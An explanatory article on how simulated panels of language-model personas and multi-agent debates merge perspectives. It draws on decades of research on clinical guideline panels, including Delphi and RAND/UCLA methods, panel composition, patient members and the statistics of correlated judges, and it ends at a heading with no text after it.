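# Merging several simulated perspectives into one AI answer: what clinical guideline panels teach

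## Guideline panels, simulated panels and the steps they share

A clinical practice guideline is a set of recommendations on how to care for people with a given condition. A panel of clinicians, research methodologists and sometimes patients usually writes it. The members read the studies, form their own judgments and agree on a text. In recent years developers have built similar panels from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A designer instructs a model to answer from a given viewpoint, role or set of values, and the resulting judgment is a simulated perspective. A simulated panel uses some procedure to merge several of these perspectives, from one or more models, into a single result. Medicine has used formal procedures to merge judgments since the 1950s.

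### One question, two panels

Cataract surgery replaces the clouded lens of the eye with an artificial one. The standard lens focuses at a single distance, so patients usually need reading glasses afterwards. Multifocal lenses focus at several distances and let many people do without glasses, but they make halos and glare around lights more common. In 2017 NICE, which issues guidelines for England's health service, advised surgeons not to offer multifocal lenses. In *GUIDE*, Lin, Di and colleagues (2026) asked two panels to reconsider whether surgeons should offer them.

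One panel was human, with a chair, four cataract specialists, a representative of healthcare providers, a commissioner (who decides which services to fund) and a lay member. The other had six AI agents in similar roles (a committee chair, two eye doctors, a provider representative, a commissioner and a patient), plus two human cataract specialists. The human committee looked at 13 trials in which multifocal lenses roughly halved the risk of still needing glasses (relative risk 0.54), and 11 trials in which the lenses made halos 3.7 times as common. Both figures had low certainty. Given these results, a patient who drives at night and a patient who hates reading glasses could want different lenses.

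Both panels moved from "do not offer" to "consider". The human committee recommended considering the lenses for people with suitable eyes who highly value seeing near things unaided. The AI-assisted recommendation was similar, but also included cost and the patient's willingness to pay. The human-only update took 23 days and the AI-assisted one took 192 minutes. The match is weaker evidence for simulated panels than it looks, because both panels included human specialists and the two teams worked from broadly similar evidence on one question.

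### Why the evidence does not settle it

Even if every number in those trials were exact, someone would still have to decide whether needing glasses less is worth seeing more halos. *Developing clinical guidelines* (Raine, Sanderson and Black, 2005) draws on the philosopher David Hume to argue that a guideline's "ought" statements can't be derived from the "is" statements of research evidence alone. Moving from evidence to a guideline also takes value judgments about what the treatment is for, and partly subjective judgments about how good the studies are and whether they apply to the patients at hand.

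GRADE, a widely used system for rating evidence and recommendations, explicitly allows for this. In *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), a panel weighs the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and patients' values and preferences. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity are secondary, and matter most when the decision is for a whole population. The panel makes a strong recommendation when the good consequences clearly outweigh the bad, and a conditional one, such as advice to "consider" a multifocal lens, when the balance is less clear. According to the European Society for Organ Transplantation's guideline on chronic lung allograft dysfunction (2026), all or almost all informed patients would follow a strong recommendation. Most would follow a conditional one, but a substantial number would not.

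Two competent panels can therefore read the same trials and disagree. *GRADE guidelines 15* notes that evidence summaries should ideally be very similar wherever a panel sits, but panels may differ in how much they value each outcome and in their threshold for an acceptable treatment. Local conditions matter too. The human cataract committee, working in China, took into account that a national purchasing round in 2023 had cut the prices of these lenses and related supplies by about 60%. *Evidence to decision and making recommendations*, guidance from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), has panels document each of these judgments separately.

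Murphy, Sanderson and colleagues' *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development* (1998) is still the main review of the research on human panels. They describe consensus development as a way to make policy decisions, not to create new knowledge, and warn that a panel can pool its members' ignorance as easily as their wisdom.

### Four formal methods

*Committee experiences of using formal consensus in healthcare guidelines* (2023), a study of British guideline committees, reports that groups generally make decisions by informal consensus, in which people talk freely with no instructions on how to reach agreement. In free discussion, only one person can speak at a time, a forceful member can steer the rest, and the wish to agree can end the discussion before anyone has looked at the alternatives. Formal methods are meant to prevent these problems by setting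 in advance who gives a judgment, when they give it, and who sees it.

The oldest of them is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, devised in the late 1940s and early 1950s for forecasting. Its members never meet. In the classical version, the organizers first ask each member which factors or ideas matter and compile the replies into a questionnaire, which members answer privately. The organizers then send each member a summary of the group's answers alongside the member's own, and each member confirms or revises their answers. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) gives three stopping points: the answers have become stable, the group has reached consensus, or a set number of rounds has been completed. The organizers then combine the final answers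 statistically. Anonymity keeps rank and personality out of the process, but members who never talk have less chance to find out why they disagree. Many health researchers now skip the opening brainstorm and start from statements based on a literature review, which is one of several variants called "modified Delphi".

The nominal group technique is a face-to-face meeting that limits when members speak. Each member first writes down ideas in silence. A facilitator then goes round the table, taking one idea from each member at a time until nobody has a new one. The group discusses each idea in turn, and then members vote or rank in private. The inventors, Delbecq and Van de Ven, expected that separating the generation of ideas from their criticism would yield more ideas and stop members from leaving the thinking to others. Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues (2024), in *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting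 Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, pass on a recommendation for an odd number of members and no more than nine, whereas *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* (2025) gives nine to twelve as usual. When guideline writers use the technique, members usually start from a set list of questions, make private judgments, hold a structured discussion, and then make private judgments again.

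RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, combined parts of both in the 1980s. The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method starts with a literature review and a long list of scenarios, each describing a specific kind of patient. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) gives an example from heart surgery of a patient with severe angina despite the best drug treatment, disease in two coronary arteries, heart function within a given range, a very positive stress test, and low to moderate surgical risk. Lists have run from about 200 scenarios for gallbladder removal to more than 3,000 for cataract surgery.

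Members rate each scenario at home on a scale from 1 (expected harms greatly outweigh benefits) to 9 (benefits greatly outweigh harms), without considering cost. A 5 can mean either that harms and benefits are about equal or that the member cannot judge. The panel then meets for a day or two. Each member receives a sheet showing their own ratings and the spread of the group's, the group discusses the scenarios on which it differed, and each member rates everything again alone. A scenario is classed as inappropriate if the median of the second ratings is 1–3, uncertain if it is 4–6, and appropriate if it is 7–9. Nobody presses the panel to agree. The discussion is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from differences caused by fatigue or misunderstanding. The method's developers call it a modified Delphi, while Murphy and colleagues classify it as a modified nominal group.

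A consensus conference looks more like a trial. The US National Institutes of Health held the first in 1977. Experts and interest groups present evidence in public to a separate panel of about ten people, and both the panel and the audience can ask questions. The panel then withdraws and writes a statement under the direction of its chair, and may include minority views where it cannot agree. Members give no private ratings and no formula combines their opinions, so the result depends on how the chair and the group interpret the discussion.

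### Several perspectives from language models

A language model produces text by drawing one fragment after another from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. In repeated sampling, the designer runs the prompt many times independently and merges the answers, for instance by majority vote. The human equivalent is what Murphy and colleagues call a staticised group, in which people work alone and the organizer pools their answers. The analogy is loose because people draw on different professional experience, while the runs differ only through random sampling from the same model.

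Personas add a difference in outlook, or at least in instructions. A persona is the description in a prompt that tells the model whose viewpoint to take. Lin and colleagues supplied eight ready-made personas, including a health economist, a biostatistician and a patient representative, and users could add others by describing a professional background. The same model, GPT-4.1, ran every agent on that panel, including the chair.

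Another option is to use different models. For the earlier stages of guideline work, such as searching for studies and extracting their results, Lin and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 on the same task. When the two outputs differed enough, the system called in a human expert. In a benchmark of 12 past NICE questions, the models disagreed on 22 full-text articles, about one in six. This check misses mistakes that both models make. All the data-extraction errors that remained in that benchmark were missing numbers that the system had not flagged.

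Agents can also exchange messages, as in multi-agent debate, where model agents answer, read each other's answers and revise their own. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) describes the layout of such a system as a directed graph, with a point for each agent and an arrow wherever one agent's output is visible to another. All agents may see each other's output, or all messages may pass through a single agent. The debate ends when the agents take a majority vote, a judge agent rules, or no agent objects any longer. Almost every system also caps the number of rounds.

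Differences between members come from sampling, personas or the choice of models. Messages act on those differences afterwards, so a designer can add them to any of these approaches. The cataract panel used personas and routed their messages through an AI chair. The chair gave every agent the full evidence, and each agent produced an assessment from its role. The chair then listed where the assessments agreed and differed, and checked them against a preset criterion for consensus. If they didn't meet it, the chair wrote targeted feedback to each agent and opened another round. Lin and colleagues call this "Delphi-like", which fits the rounds and the controlled feedback. Unlike in Delphi, the program that summarizes the views also decides when they agree.

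### The shared steps

Murphy and colleagues divide a human consensus process into five components: the questions, the participants, the information, the structure of the interaction, and the synthesis of the judgments. Once the question and the evidence are set, a somewhat finer division fits both human and simulated panels.

| Step | Human guideline panel | Simulated panel |
|---|---|---|
| Choose members | Organizers recruit specialists, generalists, patients | Designers write personas or pick models |
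| Collect independent judgments | Members rate scenarios in private | Each agent answers without seeing the others |
| Exchange and revise | Members see the group's ratings, perhaps discuss them, and rate again | Agents read other answers or a summary, and answer again |
| Facilitate | A chair or moderator runs the process | A chair agent or a fixed script passes on feedback |
| Aggregate | Median, vote, or the chair's sense of the meeting | Vote, judge agent, or consensus check |
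| Write up | Panel or staff draft the recommendation and its strength | A model drafts the text |
| Test | Outside clinicians review the result | Researchers compare it with a known answer, an existing guideline or expert ratings |

Few procedures include every step. For example, repeated sampling with a vote has no exchange, and a consensus conference has no private ratings. The later steps also cannot repair a badly framed question. When the AI system drafted the list of outcomes for the cataract review, it left out costs, and the human experts had to add them before any panel could weigh them.

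### What "better merging" means

Whether one way of merging beats another depends on what kind of question the panel has to answer.

Some questions have a checkable answer, such as whether a trial assigned patients at random or how much more common halos were. For these questions, a better procedure is one that gets the right answer more often. Most research on model debate studies questions of this kind. Tillmann reports that most of the reviewed papers define problem-solving as answering a benchmark task whose correct answer is already known.

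Deciding how many extra halos are worth accepting to read without glasses is a value judgment. It has no correct answer, so a procedure for making it can't be judged by accuracy in the ordinary sense. Researchers can study part of the question by asking patients what they prefer, and Guyatt and colleagues have panels begin with that evidence. But patients differ, and no survey determines how much weight each preference should get. For this kind of question, a better procedure is one that represents the relevant values faithfully, weights them in a way its designers can defend, and leaves a minority view visible.

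Guideline recommendations mix factual judgments with value judgments. A panel can misread the trials, or read them correctly and then apply values its patients don't share, and a reader can't tell which happened from the recommendation alone. Raine and colleagues conclude that there can be no standard for checking the validity of a consensus-based guideline, so trust in it has to depend on the rigor of the process. When a question involves both facts and values, a good merging process keeps them separate long enough for a reader to check the facts and dispute the values.

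With no humans in the final deliberation, the draft recommendations from Lin and colleagues' system agreed with NICE's on 11 of the benchmark's 12 questions. Such a score measures agreement with an earlier panel, so it depends on that panel's values and the evidence it had. A system marked against the 2017 cataract guideline would have lost a point for answering "consider", even though both new panels reached that answer.

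### Aggregation artifacts

An aggregation artifact is a feature of the merged answer that comes from the procedure rather than from the members' views or the facts. The RAND/UCLA method can produce one. Suppose five of nine panel members rate a scenario 8 and four rate it 2. The median is 8, which would make the treatment appropriate, but the method classes a scenario as uncertain when the members disagree, whatever the median. In the version that Murphy and colleagues describe, a panel of nine disagrees when at least three members rate in the 7–9 range and at least three in the 1–3 range. The published result is therefore "uncertain", although none of the nine members was uncertain. The result would have been the same if all nine had rated the scenario 5.

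The rule is defensible. Fitch and colleagues explain that the method exists to detect when experts agree, and a split panel has not agreed. The artifact arises when a reader takes "uncertain" to mean that the experts themselves were unsure. Other rules would give different results for the same nine ratings. The mean is 5.3, a rating that no member gave. A majority vote yields "appropriate", which hides four firm objections and would flip to "inappropriate" if one member changed sides.

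Artifacts also arise without arithmetic. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), which proposes a procedure that combines human experts with AI, lists "loss of conditional nuance" among the weaknesses common to many consensus processes. For example, every panel member may think a lens is suitable for some patients and wrong for others, yet the merged text may recommend it without conditions. Holding the members' judgments fixed and changing only the procedure is a check that works for all these cases, because any change in the answer must then come from the procedure.

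## Who sits on a guideline panel and how that changes its recommendations

The human committee that reconsidered multifocal lenses had eight members, four of them cataract specialists. It might have read the same trials differently with one specialist and four family doctors, but studying a single committee can't show that. Researchers have therefore given the same scenarios to panels with different members, or compared the professions within one panel. Most used the RAND/UCLA method or a similar one.

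### Specialist panels against mixed panels

Scott and Black ran two panels on gallbladder removal, one made up only of surgeons and one that mixed the relevant specialties. Murphy and colleagues report that the surgeons agreed the operation was appropriate in 29% of scenarios and inappropriate in 27%, while the mixed panel agreed it was appropriate in 13% and inappropriate in 50%. The surgeons disagreed outright less often than the mixed panel (8% of scenarios against 15%), but they also reached full agreement slightly less often (61% against 67%).

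Leape and colleagues made the same comparison for carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears a narrowed artery in the neck. The surgical panel rated 24% of scenarios appropriate and the mixed panel 14%. Murphy and colleagues' review gives much higher figures, 70% and 38%, because it counts operations on actual patients instead of scenarios. A scenario list gives rare and common kinds of patient equal weight. The difference between the panels was 10 percentage points across scenarios and 32 across actual operations.

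*Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels* (Coulter, 1995) compared how a panel of nine chiropractors and a nine-member panel of medical doctors and chiropractors rated spinal manipulation for low back pain. Murphy and colleagues report that the chiropractors rated 33% appropriate and the mixed panel 9%, but they don't say whether these are percentages of scenarios or of patients. Both panels rated manipulation inappropriate more often than appropriate, even though the all-chiropractor panel was judging its own treatment.

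Any two panels will differ a little, even if their members are similar. Chassin compared two similar panels that rated coronary angiography (X-ray imaging of the heart's arteries) four years apart. They put 82 of 96 scenarios in the same category, and none moved from appropriate to inappropriate or back. The first panel rated 68% of the scenarios appropriate and the second 64%, a much smaller gap than those between specialist and mixed panels. Similar panels don't always agree this closely. Pearson and colleagues had three groups of primary care doctors write treatment plans from the same literature review. The plans for indigestion were alike, but one group's plan for sinusitis was quite different from the other two.

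Much of this research also has a statistical problem. Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007) point out in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* that earlier researchers often treated every rating as an independent observation. Nine people who rate 500 scenarios produce 4,500 ratings, but each person has consistent leanings, and all nine sat in the same discussion. Ignoring this makes the results look more precise than they are. The studies by Scott and Black, by Leape and by Coulter each had only one panel of each kind, so no single comparison proves much. The case for a specialty effect is that the results point the same way for gallbladders, neck arteries and backs, and that a similar pattern appears within mixed panels.

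### Inside a mixed panel

Kahan and colleagues studied that pattern in five mixed panels that together rated six procedures. They sorted the members into "performers", who carry out the procedure; "related" doctors, who treat related diseases; and primary care doctors. Each panel had three or four performers, three or four related doctors and two primary care doctors (four on the cataract panel). For four of the procedures, they also calculated a conformity score, which measures how far a member moved toward the group's first-round median when rating again. A negative score means the member moved away from it.

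| Procedure | Performers: rated appropriate | Performers: conformity | Related: rated appropriate | Related: conformity | Primary care: rated appropriate | Primary care: conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary angiography | 58% | −0.17 | 45% | −0.01 | 23% | 0.02 |
| Coronary bypass surgery | 47% | 0.30 | 39% | 0.29 | 31% | 0.49 |
| Coronary angioplasty | 36% | 0.33 | 42% | 0.25 | 27% | 0.76 |
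| Carotid endarterectomy | 34% | 0.18 | 16% | 0.10 | 14% | 0.49 |
| Cataract surgery | 53% | – | 54% | – | 40% | – |
| Abdominal aortic aneurysm surgery | 38% | – | 37% | – | 29% | – |

Doctors who perform a procedure rated it about one point higher on average than primary care doctors did, with doctors in related specialties in between. Primary care doctors also moved furthest toward the median (p = 0.03).

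This movement can change a panel's result even when the median stays the same. Suppose three of nine members rate an operation 3 and the median is 7. The panel counts as split because at least three members are at each end of the scale, so the operation is classed as "uncertain". If one of the three low raters moves up to 4 in the second round, the median is still 7, but the panel no longer counts as split and the operation becomes "appropriate". The members who give way most easily can therefore determine whether the result reflects an objection.

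Primary care doctors may give way because specialists outrank them or because specialists know more about the operation. Conformity scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Vinokur and colleagues observed six consensus conferences and found that about a third of the members took part throughout, while another third said little. Members with higher status and more relevant expertise tended to participate more. Kirchler and Davis compared groups of equal and unequal status on three tasks. On the task with a demonstrably correct answer, whoever had the answer tended to prevail. On one of the two judgment tasks, the views of higher-status members best predicted the outcome in groups of unequal status. On the other, a simple majority rule predicted it equally well. If guideline panels behave the same way, rank is more of a danger when members weigh benefits against harms than when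 they check what a trial found.

A mixed panel's published ratings can also hide its divisions. *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* (Herrin, Etchason and colleagues, 1997) re-examined the ratings of a nine-member panel on abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery. Over 782 scenarios, the vascular surgeons' appropriateness ratings averaged 5.1 and the other doctors' 4.5. The panel separately rated whether surgery was necessary in 221 scenarios, and those ratings averaged 6.8 and 5.8. The surgeons' ratings were also closer to the specialty societies' guidelines. A reader who sees only the panel's summary rating could mistake a compromise between the two groups for a view they share.

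### Knowledge, interest and habit

Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*, collected 52 comparisons, 22 between members of the same group and 30 between groups. Doctors who perform a procedure tended to rate it as more appropriate than doctors who don't. People whose own work would be judged by a set of performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than others were. Comparisons of panels from different countries showed no clear pattern. Hutchings and Raine found little general evidence that members' characteristics other than specialty affect the result.

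It is less clear why specialty matters. Murphy and colleagues suggest that specialists may know the research on their own techniques better, or may know too little about the alternatives. Income and professional pride could also play a part. Simple self-interest doesn't explain Kahan's figures for angioplasty, in which a cardiologist widens an artery with a balloon. The related doctors in that comparison were surgeons, and they rated angioplasty appropriate more often than the cardiologists did, although their own operation competes with it. But a survey of American physicians about angiography after a heart attack found differences by workplace as well as by specialty. For uncomplicated cases, doctors at hospitals that offered angioplasty and bypass surgery rated angiography higher than doctors elsewhere. Doctors employed by health maintenance organizations, which provide care for a fixed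 payment per member, rated it lower than others did. Money or local habit could explain these workplace differences.

Guideline organizations usually ask members to declare payments from industry. A member's attachment to their own research or long-held opinion is harder to deal with, and it can influence recommendations most when the evidence is weak. Fretheim, Schünemann and Oxman (2006), in *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, cite two relevant studies. In the first, experts' recommendations for treating heart attacks in textbooks and major journals often didn't match the pooled results of the trials. In the second, writers of research reviews who had more expertise in the subject held stronger opinions before they started, spent less time on the review and used less systematic methods.

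A panel needs experts, since someone has to know what the operation involves. NICE's solution at the time was to let experts join fully in the discussion but not vote or help decide the final wording. This lets a panel use what specialists know while limiting their control over the conclusion, though they can still persuade the members who vote.

### The English experiment

To learn how a panel's composition affects its recommendations, and not only that specialties differ, researchers need many panels that vary in a planned way. A team based mainly at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine ran such an experiment in England on chronic back pain, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue syndrome. General practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) had said they would welcome guidance on these conditions, which had no national guidelines and which doctors often treated in ways that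 research didn't support. The panels considered four treatments: cognitive behavioral therapy, behavioral therapy, a brief psychodynamic talking therapy, and antidepressants.

Carpenter and colleagues describe a questionnaire that set out 64 scenarios. Each paired a treatment with a condition, and some added a detail, such as signs of depression or the patient's belief that the illness had a physical cause. Panel members rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that the treatment was a good way to improve physical functioning.

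Sixteen groups of about eleven people rated the scenarios by mail, met for a facilitated discussion and rated them again in private. Half the groups had only GPs, and half mixed GPs with mental health professionals. Half received a systematic review of the literature. Half assumed the National Health Service's actual resources, and half assumed ideal ones. Each of the eight combinations had two groups. Four larger groups worked only by mail. Two of these were mixed and two had only GPs, and all four received the literature review and assumed realistic resources.

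In all, 346 people completed both rounds. The team had selected invitees at random from national lists, but only 5.8% of the GPs and 15.5% of the mental health professionals invited to the meetings took part in the first round. People with a particular interest in these conditions may well have been overrepresented.

In Carpenter and colleagues' model for chronic fatigue syndrome, GPs initially rated cognitive behavioral therapy about 1.2 points lower than mental health professionals did, behavioral therapy about 0.6 points lower, and the other two treatments about 0.3 points higher. Profession also affected how much members changed their ratings between rounds. Age and sex had smaller effects. For example, women, but not men, gave higher ratings when they assumed ideal resources.

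In the main results, published in 2004, the 16 groups that met agreed with the research evidence in 51% of 192 scenarios. The 192 is probably a count across groups (12 pairings of treatment and condition × 16 groups), since the questionnaire had only 64 scenarios. Agreement was more likely if the group had received the literature review, and also if the evidence fitted what clinicians already believed. The assumption about resources made no difference to agreement. Groups made up only of GPs agreed with the evidence more often than mixed groups.

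### The case for mixed panels, and the trouble with it

In England, adding a second profession moved panels further from the evidence, which is awkward for anyone who favors mixed panels. The usual argument for them, which Fretheim and colleagues take partly from a US Institute of Medicine report, is that members from several disciplines balance each other's biases and are more likely to find all the relevant evidence, judge it critically, foresee practical problems, and win support among the people who will use the guideline. Fretheim and colleagues acknowledge that this argument rests largely on logic.

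One possible reason is that the mental health professionals had their own treatments to defend, although GPs were not neutral either, since they prescribe antidepressants. One could defend mixed panels by arguing that agreement with the research is too narrow a test, because trials measure average effects and the scenarios describe particular patients. Recordings of four of the meetings showed members using clinical experience to qualify the research findings. But this defense is weaker here than it would be elsewhere, because the team deliberately chose conditions in which practice had moved away from the evidence.

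The experiment compared one single-profession panel with one kind of mixed panel, and the GPs on their own did better on these four treatments. That doesn't show that surgeons on their own would do better on surgery, and the gallbladder and carotid studies suggest that they would at least be much readier to operate. To choose a single-profession panel, organizers would have to know in advance which profession will read the evidence most fairly, and they usually don't. Hutchings and Raine, who both worked on the English program, still preferred multi-specialty groups two years later because they can consider a wider range of opinions. The safer lesson from the experiment is to give panels a literature review, which brought them closer to the evidence and doesn't require leaving anybody out.

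Murphy and colleagues recommend a homogeneous group for defining common ground and a mixed one for exploring areas of uncertainty. They rate the research support for this advice as limited, and results from the English groups did not support it. In *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement*, Hutchings, Raine and colleagues (2005) measured how far members' ratings lay from their group's median. Mixed groups did not disagree significantly more than groups of GPs.

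Carpenter and colleagues' estimates suggest how this could happen even though the professions differed by up to 1.2 points. Ratings varied so much between people and scenarios, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, that a 1.2-point gap between two halves of a panel would widen the overall spread by only about 5%. A panel can therefore look no more divided than another even when its two professions lean in different directions, so someone has to compare the ratings by profession to see the difference.

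When all members of a group lean the same way at the start, discussion also tends to make the group's view more extreme, so their agreement partly reflects who was invited. In experiments by Williams and Taormina, this shift happened less when a minority held the opposite view.

Organizers often choose panelists from the professions that make the decision in their own health system. A Dutch panel on enlarged prostates had only urologists, because GPs in the Netherlands don't choose between surgery and gentler treatments. A Spanish panel on heart procedures left out internists for the same reason, while an American one included two. Choosing panelists this way makes a guideline easier to put into practice, but it also makes the recommendations reflect the existing division of labor.

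### Patients and lay members

In one early study, patients agreed with each other more than with clinicians. Lomas and colleagues asked two groups of people who had had a stroke, and one group of clinicians, to list the situations in which a stroke patient most needs to be able to communicate. The two patient groups' lists had 52% of situations in common, while the clinicians' list had 37% agreement with the patients'. The question was about daily life with a stroke, which patients experience directly, so the result is little evidence of how they would judge the quality of a trial.

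*Patient Engagement and Multidisciplinary Involvement Has an Impact on Clinical Guideline Development* (Moayyedi, Marsiglio and colleagues, 2019) reports something close to a natural experiment on a whole guideline. An American panel and a Canadian panel updated their irritable bowel syndrome guidelines at the same time, meeting within a week of each other. They used the same evidence reviews, methods and lead methodologist. The American panel had ten gastroenterologists. The Canadian panel had six, plus two GPs, a psychologist, a psychiatrist, the methodologist and a patient.

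The panels reached the same or similar conclusions on 14 statements and differed on one, about the antibiotic rifaximin. Both worried about its modest benefit, its cost and antibiotic resistance. The American panel gave a conditional recommendation for it, and the Canadian panel made no recommendation. At the Canadian meeting, the patient had pointed out that people take antibiotics for infections, so patients prescribed one would think they had an infectious disease, which didn't fit how they understood their condition. The GPs and some other members found this persuasive. Nobody had raised it at the American meeting.

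The count of one difference is probably too low. Among the statements listed as similar, the Americans "recommend" the constipation drug lubiprostone, which signals a strong recommendation, while the Canadians only "suggest" it. The American panel also included relaxation therapy in its general suggestion to offer psychological treatments, while the Canadian panel declined to take a position on relaxation therapy. The two guidelines still agree on most things.

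It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the patient, because the Canadian panel also had GPs and mental health specialists, and there was only one panel of each kind. All the Canadian members who answered a survey said that the mix of disciplines had helped them form their opinion, but they took part in the process and so are not neutral judges of it. The patient and the methodologist also co-wrote the paper.

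An easier alternative is to tell clinicians what patients want. *The impact of patient preferences and costs on the appropriateness* (2019) describes panels on spinal manipulation and mobilization that heard presentations on patients' preferences and on costs before giving their final ratings. For chronic low back pain, the panel rated 450 scenarios under each of two assumptions about earlier care. After the presentations, the number of scenarios on which members agreed stayed at 177 under the first assumption and went from 197 to 198 under the second. The average of the median ratings did not change. The rifaximin case suggests one reason a patient in the room might have more effect. The patient supplied an argument that nobody had thought to look up, and could do so while the panel was discussing the drug. But two cases on different conditions can't establish that having a patient in the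 room works better.

There is otherwise little research on lay members. Moayyedi and colleagues cite a review of 71 articles on patient involvement in guidelines, most of them qualitative studies with no comparison panel that judged the same data without patients. They found one other such comparison, on brain scans for dementia, in which most recommendations again matched and a few differed. The argument for including patients also rests on the need to weigh outcomes by how much patients care about them, which a panel of clinicians can only guess at or learn from surveys. But one patient on a panel of twelve has a single vote, usually has the lowest status in the room, and cannot represent all patients with the condition.

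### How many members

Murphy and colleagues conclude that a panel's reliability falls quickly below about six members and improves little above about twelve. Reliability here means how closely a second panel of the same kind would reproduce the first one's ratings. Each added member improves reliability less because, by the standard Spearman–Brown formula, the average of *k* members' ratings has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the correlation between two individual members' ratings.

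In a study of ratings of the quality of medical care, Richardson needed 16 to 28 judges to reach a reliability of 0.95, which implies a correlation between judges (*r*) of roughly 0.4 to 0.54. With an *r* of 0.4, a panel of three has a reliability of 0.67, a panel of six 0.80, a panel of twelve 0.89 and a panel of twenty-four 0.94. Going from three members to six raises reliability about as much as going from six to twenty-four.

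These figures assume that members rate separately. When larger groups meet, a few people tend to do more of the talking, although experiments with groups of six and twelve have found few differences in what they decide. RAND chose nine members for its early panels because nine allowed some diversity and still let everyone speak, and later panels have had from 7 to 15. Nine remained common partly because the original definition of disagreement was written for nine ratings. When a member is absent, the organizers have to change the definition, and a scenario's classification can then depend on who is absent.

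Many guideline panels are bigger than this. Fretheim and colleagues cite a survey of 18 prominent guideline organizations, whose groups typically had 10 to 20 members from three to five disciplines. *American College of Radiology Appropriateness Criteria®* (2023) analyzes 34 sets of imaging recommendations released in 2021 and reports a median panel size of 17. The 602 seats went to 383 experts, so many people sat on more than one panel. There are reasons other than reliability to make a panel large, such as giving every affected profession a seat.

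A panel can be consistent and still be wrong. Twelve surgeons will closely reproduce the judgment of another twelve surgeons, including any bias they share. In a theoretical study, Hogarth found that when members agree closely with each other but their opinions bear little relation to the truth, a group of more than about five is no more accurate than a group of five. In some circumstances, adding a member who lowers the group's agreement improves its accuracy more than adding someone whose individual judgment is better.

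## Choosing simulated perspectives and measuring how independent they are

The six agents on the AI cataract panel were one model with six sets of instructions, so they were less independent than twelve surgeons who share a bias but trained in different hospitals and treated different patients. A persona can change what the model focuses on, such as night driving for the "patient" and cost for the "commissioner". It can't add clinical experience or knowledge of a trial that was missing from the model's training data. If the model has learned something wrong about how a lens works, every persona is likely to repeat it.

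Ten personas in one model therefore count as fewer than ten independent experts. The number depends on how often the personas make the same mistakes, which researchers can measure on questions with known answers.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The classic argument for asking many people is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that votes between two options, one of them correct. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions of the original version: all members are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, each picks exactly one option, and they vote independently. If each of *n* members (an odd number) is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

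P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*. When *p* is above one half, P approaches 1 as the group grows. With *p* = 0.7, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of nine 90% and a majority of twenty-five 98%. When *p* is below one half, the theorem runs in reverse and a bigger group is more reliably wrong.

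Members are independent if, once the correct answer is fixed, learning that one member got it wrong gives no clue about whether another did. Independent members can still agree often, since people who are usually right usually give the same answer. Hard questions break this condition even among strangers, because a question that misleads one expert tends to mislead others. Shared training makes shared errors even more likely. If all members always answer alike, the majority is right with probability *p*, the same as a single member, however many vote.

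### Counting correlated members

The cost of shared mistakes is easiest to calculate for numerical judgments that a panel averages, such as ratings from 1 to 9. Suppose each member's error has variance σ², which measures how widely the errors scatter, and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The sum of *n* errors then has variance *n*σ² from the members taken singly, plus *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

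σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

Adding members shrinks the second term, but the first doesn't depend on *n*, so no amount of recruiting reduces it. The average of *m* independent members would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent members who would do equally well, known as the effective panel size:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, ten members count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent members, and a hundred count as 1.98. As the panel grows, the count approaches a limit of 1/ρ, which is 2 at this correlation.

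The formula for effective panel size looks almost the same as the Spearman–Brown formula for reliability, in which a high correlation between members is good. But Spearman–Brown uses the correlation between members' *ratings*, which can agree because everyone sees the truth or because everyone makes the same mistake, and you can't tell which from the ratings alone. Effective panel size uses the correlation between members' *errors*, which can't be calculated without knowing the right answer.

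The formula also assumes that every pair of members is equally correlated, and it covers only the scatter of their errors. If every member overrates a lens by one point, the average will be one point too high, even if the members are otherwise independent.

Hogarth found that a new member who lowers the group's agreement can help more than a better judge, which follows from similar arithmetic. As Murphy and colleagues explain, Hogarth measured a group's validity, meaning the correlation between its average judgment and the truth. For judgments on a common scale, the group's validity is the sum of the members' individual validities divided by √(*n* + 2*S*), where *n* is the number of members and *S* is the sum of the correlations between pairs of members.

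If three members each have a validity of 0.4 and their judgments correlate at 0.6, their combined validity is 0.47. Adding a fourth member who has a validity of 0.5 and correlates with the others at 0.7 raises that to 0.49. Adding instead a member who has a validity of only 0.3 but correlates with the others at 0.1 raises it to 0.52. So a designer who picks the models or personas with the best individual scores may not get the best panel.

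### How often language models make the same mistakes

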